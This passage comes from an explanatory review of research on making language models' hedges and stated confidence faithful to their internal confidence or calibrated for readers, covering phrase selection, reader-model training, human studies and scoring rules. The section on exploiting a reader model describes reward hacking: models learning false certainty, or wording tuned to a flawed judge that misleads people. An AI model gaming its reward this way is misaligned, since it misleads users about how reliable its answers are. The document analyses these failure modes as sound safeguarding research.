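If an answer is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5 and a true match of 1. If the model estimated a match of 0.9 for the first answer, Z is 0.99 and the advantage rises to about 1.0. If it estimated 0.2 for the second, Z is 0.36 and the advantage rises to only 0.68. The model therefore learns more from the answer whose match it estimated more accurately. Training doesn't increase the advantage of answers with below-average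 faithfulness, so the model can't gain by giving an unfaithful answer and correctly predicting that it's unfaithful.

Liu and colleagues also let the model help choose its 2,000 training questions from PopQA. It rated how well its wording had matched its confidence on each one, and they kept the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. These are the average scores over all ten sets of questions:

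| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra weight | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the extra weight, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with numbers turned into words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to make their wording more faithful. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen3. This training avoided the loss of accuracy that Eikema and colleagues found, perhaps because it rewarded right answers.

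The extra weight helped Qwen3 a lot, but the reason is less certain. The multiplier is never below 1, so part of the benefit could come from giving good answers more influence, regardless of the model's assessment of them. The method is also sensitive to the choice of multiplier. Changing it from 1 + Z to 2 + Z lowered Llama's score to 0.76 and its accuracy to 22%.

Liu and colleagues stress that the method works on many subjects after reinforcement learning on PopQA alone, but the models had already been trained on answers from all ten sets. The researchers used 1,800 of these answers, with the internal confidence filled in, to teach the models the format. Without this step, Llama scored only slightly lower, but Qwen3 averaged about 0.69, close to what it reached with Eikema and colleagues' method. Much of Qwen3's apparent transfer therefore depended on having seen examples from every set.

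### Choosing the words afterwards

For the second stage, Liu and colleagues collected hedges that people had rated in the survey *Perception of Probability Words* and in Tao and colleagues' study of model-written sentences. They sorted the hedges by average rating into groups 5 percentage points wide. For each sentence, a program picks 20 hedges at random from the group that matches the stated confidence. An editing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then selects from these and rewrites the answer. It is given instructions about style and audience and is instructed not to change any facts.

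Developers have two reasons to keep the choice of wording separate from training. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more alike, and the faithfulness score doesn't penalise a model for using the same hedge every time, so a model trained directly on wording might end up using only a few phrases. Separation also lets a developer change the wording without repeating the expensive training, whereas Eikema and colleagues' method requires new training for each new table. If a model is 42% confident, one editor could write "unlikely" for American intelligence officials and another "a realistic possibility" for British ones, as their official scales require, while a third could print the number.

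The drawback is that a second model must edit every answer, and models often change the certainty of text they rewrite. That seems to have done little harm here, since the scores barely changed when words replaced numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both chose the hedges and judged how confident they sounded, which weakens the comparison. But the scores were similar (0.79 to 0.84) when GPT-5 Mini or Qwen3 8B did the editing, so the result doesn't depend on using the same model for both jobs.

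Liu and colleagues also asked three graduate students who work with language models to compare the two-stage answers with those of models trained by Eikema and colleagues' method. Each student judged 120 examples, with three answers from each method. The students preferred the two-stage answers at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the audience, and they agreed closely with one another. In a separate example, the two-stage answer about *Compliance* gave Magnolia Pictures as a best guess that could easily be wrong.

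The students judged style and did not report what probability they took from any answer, so the comparison can't show whether the hedges conveyed the intended confidence. The result for variety was also almost inevitable, because one method was limited to nine phrases and the other drew from a long list.

Varying the phrases may even make them harder for readers to interpret. Official scales repeat the same few terms so that people can learn them. A chatbot that words 45% in a new way every time sounds more natural, but gives its users less chance to learn what each phrase means. Repeating the same phrases might be better for someone who reads hundreds of answers from the same system.

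### Correcting the confidence before choosing the phrase

Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence also reproduces any errors in that confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a method that aims for calibration instead. The method first corrects the confidence using a record of right and wrong answers, then rewrites each answer at the time of use, leaving the answering model unchanged.

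The method treats confidence as a distribution with two parameters, α and β, like the beta distributions that Wang and colleagues fitted to phrases. There are several ways to estimate it. The most successful is to draw 20 answers and group those with the same meaning. If 18 agree, α is 18 and β is 2, which gives a mean of 0.90. The next steps are:

1. **Correct the mean.** The new mean is μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b), where μ is the old mean, logit(μ) is the logarithm of μ ÷ (1 − μ), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers fit w and b to the first 30% of the questions, for which they know the right answers. If w is 0.5 and b is −0.4, a mean of 0.90 becomes 0.67. The sum α + β stays at 20.
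2. **Find phrases.** A program takes the 30 hedges in its list whose means are closest to 0.67, then keeps the five whose whole distributions are most similar.
3. **Rewrite.** A language model rewords the answer using those five as a guide.

Eikema and colleagues' table would have given this answer the hedge "very likely", since 90% of the samples agreed. The correction moves the hedge closer to "likely", because answers with that much agreement have been right only about two-thirds of the time. The corrected hedge better reflects how likely the answer is to be right, but the developer has to know the right answers to a sample of similar questions. The correction can also lead to different hedges for two answers that originally had the same hedge, or none. Wang and colleagues' replacement method can't do this, because it swaps one phrase for another throughout.

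The researchers tested five open models on exam questions from MMLU, questions about misconceptions from TruthfulQA, and reading comprehension from SQuAD 2.0. The table averages the results over the models. The error is Wang and colleagues' generalised ECE.

| Questions | Error: original | Asked to hedge | Rewritten | AUROC: original | Asked to hedge | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
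| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The rewriting removed about half the error or more, while asking for hedges hardly helped. It also made the wording somewhat more informative, though the AUROC was still modest, at 0.59 to 0.66. Most of the improvement came from making answers less confident overall, and only a little came from hedging the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

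With 20 samples, α + β is always 20, so the mean of the distribution determines its width, and using the whole distribution adds no information about the particular answer. The width also reflects how many answers the researchers drew, while the width it is compared with reflects how much ratings of a phrase vary. A match between two narrow distributions therefore doesn't mean that readers will agree about the rewritten answer.

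### Faithfulness Divergence

The paper also introduces a score called Faithfulness Divergence. In spite of its name, it compares wording with the truth and ignores the model's internal confidence. The idea is to measure how surprised readers would be on learning whether the claim was true. The readers' confidence starts as a distribution with parameters α and β. Learning that the claim is true adds 1 to α, and learning that it is false adds 1 to β. The score is

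FD = (α + β) × KL(new distribution ‖ old distribution),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lower scores are better. The multiplier makes a confident error cost more when readers agree about the wording than when they don't.

The table shows a side effect of the score that matters for the results. It gives the formula's output for three ways of wording a set of claims, 80% of which are true, with α + β fixed at 20.

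| Readers' average confidence | FD if true | FD if false | Average FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.12 | 1.90 | 0.48 |
| 67% | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Honest wording, which conveys 80%, scores worse than wording that understates the confidence by 13 points. Choosing phrases to minimise this score would therefore make readers underconfident in claims that are usually true. The paper warns against using the score as a training goal and recommends reading it alongside calibration.

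The paper's headline result is that rewriting reduced the score by up to 66%. When the method used repeated answers, the average score after rewriting was between 0.46 and 0.56 for every model and set of questions. With this table, an answer that conveys 50% scores about 0.49 whether it is true or false, so rewriting every answer to convey 50% would have done about as well on this measure. The calibration errors and AUROCs are better evidence that the method works.

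### Phrase values from models

The method's list of hedges runs from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt", and language models supplied the value for each one. One model wrote 20 sentences for each hedge, based on statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) then each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded. The researchers fitted a distribution to the resulting ratings, up to 180 per hedge.

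Collecting ratings from models is much cheaper than running a survey, and it covers expressions that no psychologist has studied. Using unverifiable statements keeps the models' knowledge of the facts from affecting the ratings. The models' instructions included human ratings for reference, and in a separate check the models' combined ratings followed people's average ratings well. The values are therefore probably usable as estimates of how people, on average, read common hedges.

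The spread of the 180 ratings is a much less convincing estimate of how far readers disagree, because it comes from three models, 20 sentences and random variation between runs, not from different readers. The method uses this spread to choose phrases, so it may select a hedge that people interpret differently if the models happened to rate it consistently.

The evaluation can't catch such errors, because the same three models rated the rewritten answers. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.9 between the corrected confidence and the models' ratings of the new wording, which shows that the rewriting is precise as measured by those models. If all three rated a hedge at 70% and readers took it to mean 55%, the correlation and the calibration error would look just as good.

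A developer could fix this by replacing the models' ratings with ratings from the people who will read the answers, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Liu and colleagues' hedge list already uses average human ratings, and Eikema and colleagues' table is based on a meta-analysis of human readings. But people in those sources mostly rated phrases alone or in sentences written for the purpose. None of the three teams asked readers what probability they took from the finished answers.

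## Training models on what readers conclude

A developer can reward a model for the accuracy of the beliefs its text produces, without using a table of phrases. A reader uses the text to assign a probability to each possible answer to a question, and the model's reward increases with the probability assigned to the correct answer. Training can then respond to anything that sways the reader, including cues that no phrase table covers, such as a confident tone or a long explanation.

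It is hard to find enough human readers for this training. The first large experiment of this kind needed a forecast for each of about 770,000 texts, far too many to show to people. Developers therefore train against a reader model, a program that stands in for a human reader and estimates the probability that a text conveys.

### Calibration defined by the reader

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define a model's calibration by the forecasts people make after reading its text. Suppose a doctor who has to diagnose a patient asks a model for a clinical note, reads it, and gives each possible disease a probability. The model is calibrated for that doctor if the doctor's forecasts are calibrated.

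This definition works for long texts because it uses a reader's forecast on a particular question, which has both a probability and an outcome. A paragraph with a dozen claims has no single confidence level, and nobody can mark it right or wrong as a whole.

The definition also makes calibration depend on the reader. If 66% of the claims a model calls "likely" are true, the model is calibrated for someone who takes the word to mean 66%, but not for the typical Chinese student in the earlier experiment, who took the translated word to mean 50%.

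Calibrated forecasts matter because people use them to choose what to do. A doctor whose probabilities are right can work out how much harm each treatment would do on average. Ideally, Band and colleagues would have rewarded the model for the results of such decisions, but tracing a patient's outcome back to one paragraph is rarely possible, so they rewarded the forecasts instead.

### The logarithmic reward

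The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer:

reward = ln(reader's probability for the correct answer)

It is zero if the reader was certain of the correct answer and negative otherwise. Suppose a reader has narrowed the question of who pushed Big Bird down to Elmo and Grover:

| Reader's probability for Elmo | Reward if it was Elmo | Reward if it was Grover |
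|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |
| 0.6 | ln 0.6 = −0.51 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 |

Wording that raises the reader's probability for Elmo from 0.6 to 0.9 gains 0.41 points if the answer is Elmo and loses 1.39 if it is Grover, so it raises the average score only if Elmo is right more than about 77% of the time.

If answers like this one are right 60% of the time, a reader at 0.9 earns the model −0.98 on average and a reader at 0.6 earns it −0.67. If they are right 90% of the time, the averages are −0.33 and −0.55. In both cases the accurate probability scores better. To see why this always holds, let p be the true chance that the answer is right and q the reader's probability. Then

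average reward = p · ln(q) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is p ÷ q − (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p. The average is therefore highest when the reader's probability equals the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and the Brier score is another example.

Unlike the expected calibration error, this reward penalises uniform hedging. The earlier model, which is right 90% of the time on half its claims and 50% of the time on the other half, averages a reward of −0.61 if its wording always conveys 70%. Its average rises to −0.51 if its wording conveys 90% for the first half and 50% for the second.

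### Teaching Llama 2 to write for a reader

Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, using trivia questions with known answers:

1. Anthropic's Claude 2 turned each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject.
2. For 10,000 requests, Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs each. Claude 2 merged each set of eight into one paragraph that stated confidence according to how many of them agreed. If six of the eight named the same band, for example, the summary might give it 75%. The researchers then trained Llama 2 to write such summaries directly.
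3. Claude 2 read paragraphs on another 20,000 questions and forecast the answers. Two smaller models learned to imitate it, one by listing the answers a paragraph offered and the other by giving each a probability. Together they formed the reader model.
4. Llama 2 wrote paragraphs for 40,000 more questions. The reader model made its forecasts, and reinforcement learning made paragraphs with higher rewards more common.

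The summaries in the second step resemble the training data for table-based methods, because the stated confidence comes from how much repeated answers agree. If Llama 2 often repeats the same mistake, training on the summaries teaches it to sound sure of that mistake. The last step corrects this by lowering the reward whenever a reader believes the mistake.

### Results with simulated and human readers

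The main comparison was with a Llama 2 model trained only to give correct answers, using reinforcement learning. The error in this table is the expected calibration error of the reader's forecasts. Claude 2 was the reader in every row except the first.

| Test | Trained for correct answers: accuracy | Error | Summaries only: accuracy | Error | Full method: accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
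| Trivia, human readers | 60% | 0.40 | 57% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.12 |
| Trivia | 63% | 0.37 | 61% | 0.17 | 65% | 0.11 |
| *Jeopardy!* questions | 64% | 0.36 | 62% | 0.16 | 66% | 0.09 |
| School and college science | 56% | 0.44 | 55% | 0.31 | 57% | 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | 38% | 0.62 | 39% | 0.39 | 39% | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 40% | 0.60 | 44% | 0.30 | 47% | 0.27 |

The model trained for correct answers is a weak baseline because it stated no confidence. The simulated evaluation counted every answer as 100% certain, so the model's error was just the share of answers it got wrong, and any reasonable hedging would have reduced it. The model trained only on summaries is a better comparison, and the reader-based reward improved on it in every row. With human readers, the margins of error overlap slightly (0.135 to 0.192 for summaries only and 0.091 to 0.145 for the full method), so the size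 of the improvement is uncertain.

In plots, the full method's trivia forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities and stayed close to the actual accuracy throughout, so its low error did not come from giving everything the same confidence.

Calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects. The biomedical error of 0.34 almost certainly reflects overconfidence. With 39% of answers correct, average confidence would have to be about 5% for underconfidence to produce an error that large.

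For the biographies, the model wrote paragraphs about 500 people with Wikipedia entries, and Claude 2 split these into separate claims and checked them. Claude 2 converted likelihood phrases to probabilities using ten published values, such as 75% for "likely", so the error depends partly on those values. Some of the gain in accuracy came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

Band and colleagues chose 15 crowdworkers from 117 applicants, then dropped five whose judgments often differed from Claude's. The remaining ten supplied most or all of the human forecasts, which covered 1,008 questions. Even after this screening, the workers' confidence in the full method's answers correlated with Claude's at only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between workers on a small sample.

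Many of the trained model's statements of confidence were percentages. For example, its biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne gives 75%, 50% and 90%, alongside a few expressions such as "I believe". People differ much less in how they interpret "75%" than "likely", so the experiment is good evidence that reader-based training can teach a model which number to state, but weak evidence that it can teach a model which phrase to use. Band and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying how closely people and models agree about ambiguous wording.

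The researchers also told readers, human and simulated, to ignore what they already knew. A real doctor who has seen supporting test results may read "60%" and conclude 85%. If the model based its 60% on the same test results, the doctor has counted them twice. The crowdworkers could also see the correct answer, because they had to mark whether the paragraph's leading answer matched it, and some may have found it hard to ignore.

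### Rewarding what a listener accepts

A simpler signal is whether the reader accepts the answer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained a "speaker" model, Mistral 7B, on this signal. The speaker gave ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and was told to let its wording reflect its confidence. A second copy of Mistral 7B, the "listener", was told to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to accept or reject each answer on its phrasing alone.

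The researchers then ranked the outcomes. The two best, ranked equally, were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that it rejected. Rejecting a right answer was worse, and accepting a wrong one was worst. They used this ranking to build 13,785 pairs of better and worse answers, and trained the speaker to make the better answer in each pair more probable.

For the human test, five crowdworkers judged answers to 100 questions as if a teammate in a trivia game had given them. After leaving out cases where the workers knew the answer themselves, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had these counts:

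| Outcome | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answer rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 17 of 41 wrong answers from the trained model, compared with 32 of 42 before training, and accepted right answers about as often as before. The drop is large for a change in wording, but five people are too few to represent readers in general. Some of the drop probably came from the model declining to answer more often. In a larger automated test, the model declined 25% of questions after training, up from 1%, which lowered its overall accuracy from 55% to 45%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same.

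Besides changing the model's hedges, training made it add more detail when it was right and sometimes take on an authoritative tone. When asked which month Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and added "Duh." A phrase table would not have produced that remark. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users might find it rude.

Acceptance is a less precise training target than a probability. The listener counted as accepting an answer if its probability of accepting was above 66%, so wording that produced a 70% probability was treated the same as wording that produced 99%. That may be enough for a trivia player who can only accept or reject an answer. But a patient who would try a treatment at 70% and have surgery only at 95% needs the model to distinguish 70% from 99%.

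### How training can exploit a reader model

Reinforcement learning finds whatever wording raises the reward, whether or not it would inform a person. The reader model's mistakes therefore become opportunities.

Some loopholes are purely arithmetical. Band and colleagues' reader model scores each candidate answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. A paragraph that led it to give 0.9 to both Elmo and Grover would score −0.11 if either was right, although no real reader could believe both. The researchers prevented this by subtracting five times the difference between the total probability and 1, a penalty of 4 points in this example.

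The reward can also favour false certainty if a paragraph names only one answer. The reader model gives unnamed answers a probability of zero, which the training program raises to 0.0001 to keep the logarithm finite. Suppose the answer "Elmo" is right 60% of the time and the paragraph names no other answer. Saying "60%" then gets an average reward of −6.0, including a penalty for leaving 40 percentage points unassigned, while claiming certainty averages −3.7. The honest figure gets a higher reward only if the paragraph also names plausible alternatives. The trained model still hedged, perhaps because another penalty kept it close to the version trained on summaries.

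The speaker can also raise its score in a subtler way, by relying on the reader model's own knowledge. In the earlier example, a judging model reads "possible" as 65% in true claims and 15% in false ones. If half of the speaker's claims are true, writing "possible" every time would score −0.30 on average, while wording that accurately conveys 50% would score −0.69. Training would therefore teach the speaker to write "possible" everywhere.

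Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their listener model accepted most answers when the speaker was a copy of the same model, even though the listener was instructed to ignore its own knowledge. They therefore replaced the answer in each text with a placeholder so that the listener would judge the phrasing.

Even a reader model with no such bias can interpret words differently than people do. The models that Petridis and colleagues tested interpreted "possible" as a probability of about 51%, 14 points above the human benchmark. A speaker model trained with such a reader would learn to use the word for claims that are true about half the time, and people would underestimate how likely those claims are. An evaluation that used the same reader model would not reveal this error.

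A reader model that always gives the same number for a phrase also hides disagreement among readers. Suppose a claim has a 40% chance of being true, and half of readers take "possible" to mean 20% while the other half take it to mean 60%. The average reward over these readers is −0.77, compared with −0.67 for a phrase that everyone takes to mean 40%. Training against a varied group of readers would therefore favour phrases that people agree on, but with a single reader model that puts "possible" at 40%, both phrases would earn the same reward.

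Testing the finished model on people is the best safeguard, and both teams did it. Band and colleagues measured an error of 0.12 with crowdworkers and 0.11 with Claude, so their model had not learned tricks that worked only on programs. That is reassuring for text full of percentages, but a reader model and a person could differ more in how they interpret phrases and tone.

### What people infer from answers

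Experiments with people show which cues a good reader model would need to reproduce. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. Each participant judged 40 answers, which came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations therefore left out useful information about the models' errors that was present in those probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has written an answer, it produces text that fits that answer, so the explanation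 sounds sure whatever the model's confidence was.

In a further experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. People's confidence in the answers rose with each step up in stated certainty, but it also rose with length. People were more confident after reading long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident after a bare statement of the answer and its certainty. The extra text didn't help them spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

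"Somewhat sure" conveys more confidence before a long explanation than on its own, which is a problem for any method that only chooses the phrase. A reward based on a reader model's interpretation could correct for length, but only if length affects the model as much as it affects people.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the phrase to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But nobody had used a system that worded its answers this way, and the researchers had chosen the cut-offs between the three phrases using the same data.

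Better estimates did not lead to better answers, since knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the reader has no other source. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were allowed to look things up. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers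 were wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 58% | 74% | – |

First-person hedges clearly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products cites the experiment in recommending first-person hedges, but warns that they should be tested on real users because they can backfire.

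The case for first-person hedges is weaker than this suggests. The two hedged groups did not differ clearly in agreement or accuracy, only in willingness to use the system. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more (from 85% to 71%) than first-person hedges did (from 80% to 73%).

The hedges seem to have worked mainly by making people careful. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (74%) as on hedged ones (76%), which suggests that seeing some hedges made them warier of the whole system. Caution helped because the system was wrong half the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, random hedges could easily have made people's answers worse.

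Small differences in wording may also change what people do. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between the first two may be due to chance. More data like this could help train a reader model to predict both the probability people would state and whether they would act on the answer.

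### Later methods that reward the stated number

Several later methods keep the scoring rule but apply it to a number that the model states about itself, with no reader involved. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), in which a model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states its confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the general form of the reward. With the Brier score it is

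reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27. In general, honest confidence in an answer with probability p of being right earns p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and then stating the true probability.

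If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which would earn zero. The Brier score removes this incentive because its penalty never exceeds 1. Band and colleagues could use the logarithm because their reward depends on the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer, so an absurd answer gains nothing.

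*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that training reasoning models only on whether their answers are right can make calibration worse while accuracy improves. RLCR is designed to address this problem. In tests on varied questions, it substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high. A related method, DCPO, trains the reasoning and the confidence statement separately so that improving one doesn't undo gains in the other.

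*LoVeC* (2025) extends this kind of training to long texts by having the model attach a numerical confidence score to each sentence. It uses numbers instead of phrases such as "I believe" because software can process the scores without changing the text.

These methods improve a model's probability estimates but don't determine how to word them. A developer who wants phrases must still choose one for "0.6", and the choice depends on who will read it. Band and colleagues' definition suggests how to adapt the wording to different readers. A developer could collect forecasts from Chinese readers, from nurses or even from one regular user, fit a reader model to each audience, and reward wording that leads that audience to accurate probabilities.
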